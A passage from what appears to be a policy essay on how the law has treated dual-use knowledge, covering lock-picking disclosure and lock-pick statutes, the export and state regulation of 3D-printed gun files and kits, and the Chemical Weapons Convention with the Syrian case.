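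A paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard proposes shortening the life of vulnerabilities, which doesn't require governments to agree on who is a good customer. If software makers found and fixed flaws sooner, a stolen or misused exploit would work for less time, and AI models that find vulnerabilities could speed this up. Faster fixes would make spying harder for governments with a warrant as well as those without one, and they wouldn't help people whose phones no longer receive updates.

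## Why is lock-picking knowledge mostly legal?

People argued about publishing security flaws long before software existed. In 1851 Alfred Hobbs, an American who had come to London's Great Exhibition to promote a New York firm's locks, opened two English locks that the public thought unpickable. One was Chubb's "detector" lock. The other, made by Bramah, had stood for decades in the firm's shop window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. According to Lockwiki's *Alfred Charles Hobbs*, he was allowed thirty days and opened it after 24. Grace's Guide's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* puts the attempt at some 45 hours, or about two hours a day if both are right. Bramah said Hobbs had used a trick, got lucky or damaged the lock. But Hobbs locked and reopened it with a key he had made, and he eventually got the prize.

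Some people thought Hobbs was teaching burglars their trade. He answered them in an 1853 book on locks, edited by Charles Tomlinson. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," he wrote, and they already knew more than honest people could teach them. He compared the objection to a recent scare about London milk. Timid people had opposed exposing how dealers adulterated it, in case others learned the trick, but the milkmen already knew it and only the customers learned anything. *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, by the security researcher Matt Blaze, reprints the passage.

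The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a milkman who adulterates his milk already knows how, while a burglar has to learn about a lock that somebody else made. Hobbs also sold a rival product, so he gained when customers lost faith in English locks. George Price, who wrote *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, complained that Hobbs had taught "every lock-picker in England" to open both locks. Yet by Price's own account, the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and very few people knew about it. So some rogues probably did learn something in 1851, but customers could have learned it much sooner.

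By the 1950s locksmiths had become much more secretive than Hobbs. Clyde Lentz and Bill Kenton's 1953 manual on opening safes advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered the art.

### The master-key paper

Many offices, schools and apartment buildings use master-keyed locks, in which each ordinary key opens one door and a master key opens them all. In *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), which a computer security journal published in 2003, Blaze showed that anyone with one ordinary key and the lock it fits could work out the master key. A person can test each part of the master key separately, so the number of tries adds up instead of multiplying. This is like checking a 40-bit encryption key one bit at a time, in 40 tries instead of a trillion. The method worked every time Blaze tried it on systems in use, which had locks from five manufacturers and whose managers had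 given permission. He also compared master keys to key escrow, since both depend on a central secret that opens everything.

The method wasn't new. John Schwartz of the New York Times reported in *Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003) that Lloyd Seliber, an instructor at the lock company Schlage, taught it to locksmiths and said it had "been true for 150 years". But Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police, said security managers had never heard of it. He gave instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a master key.

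In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze wrote that most of the angry locksmiths who sent him letters said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. A few also said it couldn't work. In a later thread, *I was recently reminded of this*, he recalled death threats and a trade magazine that invited prominent locksmiths to denounce him every month.

The two main complaints don't quite cancel each other out, although Blaze thought they did. Every locksmith might have known the method while few thieves did, in which case publishing it would have helped thieves. Bruce Schneier, the security writer whose book featured in the encryption cases, raised a bigger problem for the locksmiths' position. He argued in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that locksmiths and criminals had known about the weakness for more than a century while the people buying the locks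 had no idea.

Blaze replied that nobody could warn building managers without also alerting thieves, or tell how many thieves already knew the method. A draft of his paper had leaked online, and several people he told about the method remembered using part of it to get into rooms at college. He also blamed secrecy for the locks' poor quality. Some designs resisted the attack, but they had nearly vanished from the market because customers saw no reason to choose them.

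That last argument is weaker than it looks. Seliber told Schwartz that his company already recommended harder-to-copy keys, at an extra 1 to 2 percent of the cost of each door, and that builders were often told to choose the cheaper option. Customers who knew the risk might still have bought the cheaper lock. Publication also does less good for locks than for software, because a software maker can send out a fix, while somebody has to change locks one by one. Blaze later accepted that publishing such methods might help criminals but thought the benefits were larger. He argued this from principle, without counting thefts or replaced locks, so his conclusion is reasonable but unproven.

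### What American law punishes

American states mostly treat lock picks like crowbars, which people may own as long as they don't intend to burgle with them. TOOOL's *Lockpicking Laws in the United States*, a survey by a hobbyists' club, quotes the statutes state by state. Nearly all the statutes on burglary tools require proof of criminal intent, and five states have no specific law.

Virginia, Nevada and Ohio go further and treat possession as prima facie evidence of intent, which is enough to convict unless the accused offers a better explanation. Mississippi does so only if the tools are concealed, and its courts have held that tools in a car's trunk are concealed but tools on the back seat are not. The Code of Virginia's *Possession of burglarious tools, etc* exempts only a "licensed dealer", a term that TOOOL's lawyers couldn't find defined anywhere. But Virginia courts hold that the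 statute doesn't prohibit mere possession, and prosecutors must still persuade a jury. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Possessing criminal tools*, the presumption applies to any article designed for criminal use. For articles that criminals often use, prosecutors also need suspicious circumstances. A locksmith's pick could arguably fall into either group.

It is hard to know whether such presumptions prevent burglaries. Researchers could compare Virginia with West Virginia, which has no burglary-tool statute, if police in both states recorded how burglars got in.

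Louisiana lists burglars' tools alongside guns in its statute on the illegal carrying of weapons. Prosecutors there still have to prove intent to commit a crime, just as they do in states that classify the same items as tools, so in this case at least, the label made little difference to the rule.

A few rules restrict the picks themselves. California requires anyone who supplies a lock pick to record the recipient's name, address and driving licence number, and to keep the record for a year in case police want it. Illinois bans knowingly selling picks made for breaking into buildings. Since 1988, Title 39 of the U.S. Code has allowed people to mail locksmithing devices only to lock manufacturers and distributors, genuine locksmiths and repossessors, and car makers and dealers, which excludes hobbyists. That section covers only the mail and doesn't restrict books or instructions.

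### Instructions and videos

Of the statutes TOOOL quotes, only New Jersey's mentions instructions. It makes publishing plans for burglars' tools a crime, and Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024) shows that the state grades this offence as seriously as making the tools and more seriously than possessing them. But New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, *Publication of Plans or Instructions for Burglar's Tools* (2003), requires prosecutors to prove that the publisher's purpose was to have the plans used in a burglary or similar crime. Knowing that a burglar might read them isn't enough. Blaze wrote to warn building managers, so he would have been safe under this test.

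Possessing a tool can therefore count against its owner in a way that knowledge doesn't. In Virginia, for example, carrying lock picks is evidence of criminal intent, but a book on lock-picking creates no such presumption.

Proven Industries, a Florida lock company, recently tried to suppress a video of someone opening its $130 trailer lock. The company had posted its own video boasting about the lock, according to VICE's *Lock Company Tried Suing a Guy for Picking Its Lock. It Backfired*. In April 2025 Trevor McNally, a former Marine with seven million followers, showed himself opening one with a strip of aluminium from a drinks can, and nearly ten million people watched. Technically, he bypassed the lock rather than picking it.

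Proven sued McNally in May. Locksmith Journal reported that the company alleged copyright infringement, because McNally had used part of its promotional video, as well as defamation and trade libel (false statements that damage a business). Proven also asked for an emergency order to take down his videos about its locks and stop him from posting new ones. None of those claims relied on a rule against showing people how to open locks.

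In June the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Proven Industries, Inc. v. McNally* (2025), refused the order but let Proven amend its complaint. According to Slashdot's *10M People Watched a YouTuber Shim a Lock*, Judge Mary Scriven found the video was fair use, which lets people reuse parts of a copyrighted work for purposes such as criticism. Proven dropped the case in July, after McNally's followers had heavily harassed the company, and asked the court to seal the records. Its filings had accused McNally of leaving out context, but Slashdot reports that all parties acknowledged the video was accurate.

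The case is a weak precedent because the judge gave her reasons at an early hearing and never decided the whole dispute. It mainly shows that a company with a strong motive to keep a weakness secret had to rely on copyright and reputation law.

### Japan restricts the tools

Japan took a stricter approach after a wave of burglaries by gangs who picked locks. A 2003 bill drafted by the National Police Agency banned possessing tools used only for opening locks unless the person had a "justifiable" reason, according to The Japan Times' *Crackdown eyed on lock pickers* (2003). It also banned hiding certain other break-in tools, such as screwdrivers and bars, on one's person. Offenders faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The law took effect that September. The person carrying the tool has to explain why, even if police have no evidence of a planned burglary.

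This rule is broad. In 2017 police in Hirosaki arrested a man they found in a parked car at 4:30 in the morning with two flathead screwdrivers, according to SoraNews24's *Self defense force member arrested for carrying two screwdrivers* (2017).

Japan's police counted lock-picking burglaries separately, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The figures up to 2004 come from *White paper on crime 2005* (2005), by Japan's Ministry of Justice, and the last comes from The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Lock-picking crimes tumble* (2008).

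| Year | Reported burglaries by picking | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 29,211 | |
| 2001 | 19,568 | Down 33% |
| 2002 | 19,121 | Down 2% |
| 2003 (law from September) | 9,351 | Down 51% |
| 2004 | 4,355 | Down 53% |
| 2007 | 708 | Down 84% over three years |

The law can't explain all of this decline, because just over a third of it came before 2003, and the 2003 figure includes eight months without the law. Reported crime of all kinds peaked in 2002, according to UNAFEI's *The Crime Situation in Japan* (2026). The Yomiuri Shimbun also reported that most new homes had locks that were harder to pick, and that Tokyo's police had set up a special squad against the gangs. Officers also questioned "suspicious-looking foreigners" around stations, a harm that the burglary figures don't measure.

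Still, burglaries by picking fell by 96% between 2002 and 2007, while all burglaries halved, from about 340,000 to 170,000. At least one measure aimed at picking must have worked, whether the law, the locks, the squad or all three.

Some burglars changed methods. Break-ins in which the burglar turned the knob on the inside of a door rose by about 3,500 in 2003, roughly a third of that year's drop in lock-picking, then fell in 2004. By 2008 the police were worried about gangs prising windows open with screwdrivers.

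Picking also accounted for only a small share of Japanese burglaries, about 5.6% in 2002 and 0.4% in 2007. Even if the law caused all of the fall in picking between those years, that would explain only about a ninth of the fall in burglary. Blaze likewise judged that the most common ways to enter without permission, apart from force, involve obtaining a working key.

Enforcement did not fall along with burglaries by picking. The ministry's *White paper on crime 2008* (2008) records that prosecutors received cases against 603 people for violating the law in 2007, when there were only 708 such burglaries. Perhaps police were catching burglars before they reached a door, and they may also have been arresting more people like the man with the screwdrivers.

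### One door at a time

Lock-picking knowledge may be tolerated more because of how burglary works than because people see picks as tools. A burglar has to stand at the door, can open only one at a time, and may meet the owner or the police. As Blaze pointed out, trying a key in a lock takes seconds and risks discovery, while a computer can test a cryptographic key in microseconds. Someone with a phone exploit can attack thousands of people from another country. Keeping lock-picking secret also wouldn't protect a house whose windows break easily.

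If that explanation is right, the law should be stricter about devices that open many locks or need little skill, and to some extent it is. Federal law has barred car master keys from the mail since 1971, and it also bars advertisements for them, but not for lock picks. Illinois infers an intent to commit a felony from possession of a bump key, a specially made key for opening pin tumbler locks. Japan acted after gangs had made a business of lock-picking, with tens of thousands of victims a year.

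Blaze's paper is a hard case because it showed readers how to make a key to a whole building and remained legal to publish. But a thief who followed it still had to get hold of a key, try it in the lock and go through the building in person.

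## What happened when files for 3D-printed guns were controlled as arms?

A thief who followed Blaze's paper on master keys still had to go to the building and try his key in the lock. Someone who downloads a file for a 3D-printed gun also has work left to do, but he can do it at home, and he ends up with a weapon. Almost everyone accepts that governments may regulate guns, but Americans have argued since 2013 about whether governments may regulate the file as if it were a gun.

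### What the files do

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital model in thin layers of material, often plastic. A computer-controlled milling machine carves one out of a solid block. The Fifth Circuit noted in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the first appeals ruling on gun files, that ordinary shops sold 3D printers and that people freely shared instructions for printing jewellery, toys and car parts.

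Defense Distributed, the Texas group behind the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, applied the same methods to guns. The group also has a file for the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, the part to which the other parts attach. Federal law counts only this part as a firearm, so it normally carries the serial number, and a buyer may have to pass a background check. Buyers can usually get the other parts anonymously. Someone who makes the receiver at home can therefore assemble an untraceable rifle, often called a ghost gun. Federal law allows this for personal use but not to supply others.

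In its latest appeal to the Supreme Court, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed stresses that making a gun from a file also takes software, hardware, materials and human judgement. The company has a legal interest in saying so, but it is right. A rifle also needs a barrel and other parts that a home printer doesn't supply, and any gun needs ammunition. Still, the file and the machine replace much of the skill that home gunmaking used to require, which is why officials worry.

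### The letter of May 2013

In 2012, Defense Distributed started posting gun files for anyone to download. On 8 May 2013, days after it released the files for the Liberator pistol, the State Department asked it by letter to take the files down. According to press reports that week, people had already downloaded the pistol's files about 100,000 times in two days.

The department argued that the files might be technical data about items on the munitions list, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export that needed advance approval. Officials hadn't yet decided whether the list covered the files, so the company had to remove them while it waited for a ruling. It complied, and eventually got permission to post some files that were not controlled.

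By September 2016 the letter had kept the company from posting new gun files for more than three years, but all the old ones were still on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay. Officials had run into the same problem with Zimmermann, whose encryption program had spread abroad before they investigated him.

The State Department also let the company export the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine it sold for making receivers, along with the user manual. It restricted only the files containing the machine's instructions for making them. This makes sense if the machine is a general tool and the file turns it to gunmaking. But customs officers can't stop a file that is already on a foreign server the way they can stop a machine at a port.

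### The courts and the settlement

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, joined by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. They argued that requiring approval before publication was an unlawful prior restraint on speech, and asked the courts to suspend the requirement while the case went on. In 2016 a Fifth Circuit panel refused, two to one. The majority accepted that the company had a very strong interest in its constitutional rights but thought the government's interest in national security outweighed it for the time being. They reasoned that the harm from putting the files online might be permanent, while a publisher who won at trial could still post them later.

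That reasoning is sound for new designs but weak for the Liberator, which people could still download free from other people's websites. The judges never decided whether gun files are speech or whether the munitions list covered them. They also pointed out that, whoever won, Americans could lawfully do everything the company's products allowed, because the case concerned only foreigners' access.

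The government then reversed its position. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019) recounts that in April 2018 government lawyers told the trial court that printed guns posed "unique threats" to world peace and national security. Later that month they agreed to a settlement that would let the company publish. The State Department promised to change the munitions list temporarily and to write a letter authorising the files.

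The files hadn't become safer that month, but a new administration had taken office in 2017, and the State Department was preparing to move ordinary civilian firearms from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. It formally proposed the move in May 2018. An official who no longer thought a hunting rifle belonged on the munitions list would have had trouble explaining why a file for making a weaker gun belonged there.

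Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle to stop the settlement from taking effect. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked it on 31 July, and in November 2019 he struck down the temporary change to the list. From August to November 2018, the company instead mailed the files to American customers on USB drives and memory cards, because sending them within the United States isn't an export.

### A special clause for gun files

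In January 2020 the State and Commerce departments published the rules that moved most civilian firearms, and the files for making them, to the dual-use list. Commerce's rules normally exempt published material, so anyone could have freed a gun file from control by posting it online, which the State Department had tried to stop in 2013. The states warned that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, quotes that warning approvingly.

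Commerce added a clause to close the gap. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, wrote that the rule "does not deregulate the transferred items". The states, now 22 of them along with the District of Columbia, sued anyway. In March 2020 another judge of the same court, Richard Jones, ordered the State Department to keep the gun files on the munitions list while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) overturned his order by two votes to one. The majority concluded that judges couldn't review the transfer, because the export statutes keep most such decisions out of court. The same bar on review had stopped Phil Karn, the engineer with the encryption disk, from getting his code off the munitions list in 1996, and it now stopped 22 states from keeping gun files on it. In both cases, the bar left the government's most recent decision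 in place. The ruling again left the free-speech question unanswered.

The Commerce Department took over regulation of the files on 26 May 2021. The rule, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* as it stood in August 2026, covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone posts on the internet in an electronic format and that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment.

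| What someone in the United States does | Federal export rule today |
|---|---|
| Posts a ready-to-print file for a civilian pistol or receiver on an open website | Needs a Commerce licence |
| Puts the same design in a printed book on general sale | Free |
| Sends the file privately to an American in another state | Not an export |
| Sends the file privately to a customer abroad | An export, which generally needs a licence |
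| Posts a file for a fully automatic weapon | Still a State Department matter |

In its guidance, Commerce interprets "ready for insertion" to include design files that a user must convert first, though the words seem to exclude them. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), a law firm's summary, the file type doesn't matter if software can process the file into code capable of producing the gun. None of the usual licence exceptions applies, and people who had posted files before the changeover also needed a licence.

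Encryption is the only other kind of published software or technology that gets this treatment in the section. Under the paragraph just above, it stays controlled unless it meets conditions that open-source projects can easily satisfy. The 1996 encryption rules also drew the same distinction between an uncontrolled book and a controlled website. The distinction is easier to defend for guns, because a machine can act directly on a file, while someone must turn a printed page back into a file first. MIT Press showed with PGP that people will do that if they care enough.

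The first Trump administration wrote the clause, the Biden administration kept it when it tightened firearms licensing in 2024, and it was still there after the second Trump administration revised the firearms rules in September 2025. Its effect on misuse is unclear. Because of the clause, Defense Distributed has since 2020 screened visitors to its website, sent files through encrypted transfers and refused customers outside the United States. But the old files are still in circulation, and American export law doesn't control what foreigners design for themselves. One widely copied design came from a man living in Germany, and rebels in Myanmar have carried guns made from it.

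### New Jersey's file law

Export rules don't cover a sale from Texas to New Jersey, so New Jersey acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for public nuisance and negligence unless it stopped publishing files for the state's residents to use. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state, except a licensed or registered manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or other component. It also made it a crime to print a gun without such a licence.

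This law is broader than the federal clause because it covers magazines and small components, applies to private transfers as well as websites, and doesn't depend on the recipient's nationality. *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* (Josh C, 2026) reports that a 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the second, which in New Jersey normally means five to ten years in prison.

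New Jersey's law on printable gun files doesn't require intent that anyone commit a crime with the gun. The state's law on plans for burglars' tools does require such intent, as its model jury instruction makes clear. A New Jersey locksmith may therefore publish a method for opening doors to warn their owners, but an engineer who publishes a printable receiver to show that printed guns are dangerous commits a serious crime. Legislators presumably thought that a gun part's purpose is obvious from the part itself.

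Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey in a Texas court in 2018, and courts spent much of the next eight years deciding where to hear the case. A Texas judge sent the claims to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit ruled the transfer unlawful in 2022 and told the Texas court to ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey court repeatedly refused.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled on the free-speech claim (opinion reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, 2026). The three judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code but held that it doesn't cover code with no expressive purpose or use. They said a court has to consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. They rejected the Sixth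 Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score, because writing a score doesn't by itself make anything happen. They also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

The company lost because its complaint was vague. It described "files concerning" the Liberator, for instance, which could have meant a history of the pistol. The complaint also didn't explain what the technical files communicate. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it declined.

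Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the ruling. The court did not consider whether New Jersey's law would survive if the files counted as speech, and another publisher with a better complaint could raise the question again. The ruling did change who bears the first burden in court. The Sixth Circuit had treated encryption source code as speech, so the government had to justify its rule, whereas the Third Circuit requires a publisher to show that its code expresses something before the state has to justify anything. According to Defense Distributed, a federal judge in Florida adopted the new test within two weeks in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief.

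In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested. As of early December the Court hadn't announced whether it would hear the case.

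### Regulating the kits

Most people who built ghost guns bought kits and didn't need a printer. A kit contained a nearly finished frame or receiver and the other parts, and the buyer did the last steps with common tools. Sellers treated the kits as ordinary goods and sold them without serial numbers or background checks.

In April 2021 President Biden promised new rules on ghost guns, Courthouse News reported in its coverage of the Ninth Circuit's decision. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) followed in 2022 with a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if a buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers of these kits therefore need a licence and must put serial numbers on the key parts and run background checks.

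In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in Bondi v. VanDerStok. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which someone had assembled into a working pistol in about 21 minutes. The 1968 gun law already covered weapons that people can readily convert to fire, and the majority thought such a kit plainly qualified. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule at once, the Court only had to find it valid for some products. Gun owners can still dispute its application to less complete kits.

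The case raised no serious free-speech question. ATF was regulating a box of parts that a business sold for making a gun, and the box had that purpose even though the buyer had to finish the work. The rule doesn't apply to someone who prints a frame from raw plastic without buying a kit.

### How many guns

American police sent ATF about 1,600 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The kit rule took effect in August 2022. The count rose to about 25,800 that year and 27,500 in 2023, so the annual increase slowed from about a third to about 7%.

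This is weak evidence that the rule worked. Many guns recovered in 2023 must have come from kits sold before the rule took effect, which would hide some of its benefit. Growth might have slowed anyway, and part of the earlier rise came from police getting better at recognising and reporting the guns. Tracing figures also count only guns that police find and submit.

The national totals combine kit-built and printed guns. Gun-control campaigners have collected figures from about 20 cities, where police recovered roughly 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. ATF's figures cover different places and years, so comparing the two wouldn't give a reliable share for printed guns. Printed guns were probably still a small but fast-growing minority of ghost guns.

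Some of that growth may come from people who would earlier have bought a kit, just as some Japanese burglars turned to other methods when lock-picking became harder. Printers also became cheaper and better over the same years, so the kit rule may have contributed little to the growth.

### Making the printer refuse

As printed guns became more common, some state politicians proposed regulating the printers themselves. A 2025 New York bill would have required a background check to buy a 3D printer that can make guns. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed requiring manufacturers to build in technology that blocks the printing of gun parts, and legislators in Washington State and California introduced similar bills.

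3D printers could conceivably be made to refuse gun parts, as many colour copiers already refuse to copy banknotes. But central banks print a pattern on banknotes for copiers to detect, and gun designers have no reason to mark their files. The printer would have to recognise a gun part from its shape, usually one part at a time. A strict filter would refuse some brackets, pipe fittings and toys, and a loose one would miss real gun parts. Printers that people already own would be unaffected unless their owners accepted an update, and hobbyists write much of the software that runs them.

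Like Clipper, the proposals would require a general-purpose device to include a safeguard that its user might not want. They could still stop a teenager with a new printer and no technical knowledge, much as weak default encryption mostly affected people who used whatever came with their software. A background check on printer buyers seems harder to justify, because it would burden every school and dentist that buys a printer in order to prevent a use that very few owners have in mind.

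### Banning possession

Some governments have made it a crime to possess the files. The Australian state of New South Wales has banned unauthorised possession of digital blueprints for printable guns since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Singapore's parliament passed a national ban in 2021. In 2023, Canada made possession a crime, but only if the person intends to make or traffic guns.

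A possession ban avoids the main weakness of the American export clause because the source of the file doesn't matter. A copy from The Pirate Bay is as illegal as one from Texas. But police have to search someone's devices to find the file, so they will mostly discover files while investigating something else. The ban then gives prosecutors a charge when police find a printer and a file but no finished gun. It also covers journalists, researchers and curious people who never print anything, unless they have permission or a defence. Canada's version protects them better but requires prosecutors to prove what the person intended.

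These bans suit countries where few people may own guns. In the United States, someone who wants a gun for a crime has many easier ways to get one than printing it, so a successful ban on files would prevent less violence. The strongest argument for American control of the files may therefore be that it could keep them from people abroad who might not be able to get any other pistol. Export law is aimed at those people, but the government applied it only after the Liberator's files had spread, and it doesn't cover foreign designs.

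Punishing people for making or having an unlicensed gun avoids most of the free-speech problems, because a finished gun is itself evidence and nobody has to classify a file. New Jersey does this too. However, police may not find the gun until someone has fired it.

Controls on parts can work earlier, because a business that sells kits has stock, a payment account and customers to lose. Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller* reports that in July 2026 New Jersey's attorney general sued a Pennsylvania man alleged to be one of the largest suppliers of ghost-gun products. If she wins, he may have to stop selling, and his customers would then have to find another supplier. By contrast, when Defense Distributed took its files down in 2013, people could still download identical copies elsewhere for free.

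## When has weapon-style control of a dual-use technology lasted?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has controlled chemical weapons since 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans the whole class of weapon but allows a huge civilian chemical industry to operate, even though many chemicals have both military and civilian uses. That makes it the strongest example of a weapon frame that worked, at least for most of its aims.

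### A definition based on purpose

Under the treaty's central rule, the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or an ingredient used to make one counts as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical can qualify without being inside a bomb or on any list, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

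*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the arms-control blog The Trench, stresses that prohibition is the default, with four exceptions: peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

Chlorine is a good test because the world makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. Suppose a town of 50,000 people uses 200 litres of water per person per day and disinfects each cubic metre with two grams of chlorine. It would use about 20 kilograms a day, or seven tonnes a year. A waterworks storing two tonnes has a permitted purpose, a suitable chemical and a sensible quantity, so its chlorine isn't a weapon. A store of 500 tonnes would last almost seventy years. That quantity doesn't fit the purpose, so the chlorine would count as a weapon even if nobody had built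 anything to deliver it. Small quantities can be weapons too, as were the two cylinders that Syria's air force dropped on Douma in 2018.

The classification of tear gas also depends on its use. Police may fire it at rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Inspectors have confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

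A definition based on how a chemical is used doesn't go out of date as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists had studied it as a painkiller but gave up because the safe dose was too close to the lethal one. Epibatidine isn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon. The Trench notes that Russia tends to emphasise the lists over this general criterion. Chlorine isn't on the lists either, so chlorine attacks would fall outside the treaty if the lists were the whole definition.

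### Lists, declarations and inspections

Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes three schedules and a fourth category for plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. U.S. trade rules, in the eCFR, add export limits.

| Category | Example and ordinary use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Saxitoxin, for testing shellfish | At most one tonne per country of all such chemicals together; licences; no exports to non-members |
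| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, for inks and dyes | Declarations and inspections; no exports to non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, for plastics | Declarations and inspections; certificates of end use for exports to non-members |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declarations and inspections above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

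Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. The Trench explains that the negotiators didn't expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and that the volumes involved would have made inspection impossible anyway. Using chlorine as a weapon is still illegal, but inspectors don't track supplies of it.

Each member collects reports from its own companies and passes them on. This can be a small task. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, one organisation declared Schedule 1 activity, nine declared Schedule 2 activity above the reporting threshold, and 66 declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals. Eleven had licences to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for research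 or medicine.

International inspectors then visit a selection of declared sites to check that the work matches the paperwork, sometimes by taking samples. Britain had five inspections in 2025, two of them at the government's own laboratory at Porton Down. Over the last three years, inspectors have visited about four British producers of unlisted organic chemicals a year, so a typical producer would wait around 16 years for a visit. A company planning to cheat might accept those odds, but it would also have to hide its purchases, waste and staff for years, and a customer abroad might report a matching sale.

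The organisation inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025. In 2019 it was inspecting 241 a year, according to a United Nations document. The director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs and insecurity might prevent inspectors from completing the 210 inspections planned for that year.

Many members lack complete national legislation. OPCW (2024) reported that in July 2024, 128 members had legislation covering all the basic requirements and 29 had none. Without a law, a government has no reliable way to make companies report or to prosecute someone who makes a weapon.

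### Destroyed stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapon in the American stockpile, which was also the last in any stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its verification at 72,304 tonnes. The United States finished more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline, but nobody had done anything comparable with another class of weapon of mass destruction.

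Some old weapons remain. Japan left large numbers of shells in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far. Four countries were still outside the treaty in 2023. The total includes only what governments chose to declare, and Syria's declaration was incomplete.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, had just killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stockpile and gave it up for destruction, but inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it wasn't. The government used sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack on Douma followed in 2018.

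The treaty may have caused the move towards chlorine. Sarin required a programme that Syria had promised to dismantle, while chlorine was easy to buy. If so, the controls made the deadliest agents scarcer and pushed the attacker towards a less deadly one that they didn't cover. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.

Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reported that inspectors had found rockets of the type used at Ghouta. An official told the Security Council that the new government had declared another production site, two storage sites and a chemical for making nerve agents in June 2026 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the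 first Syrian munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014.

The work is hard even with a friendly government. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the old programme. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

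### A few grams of nerve agent

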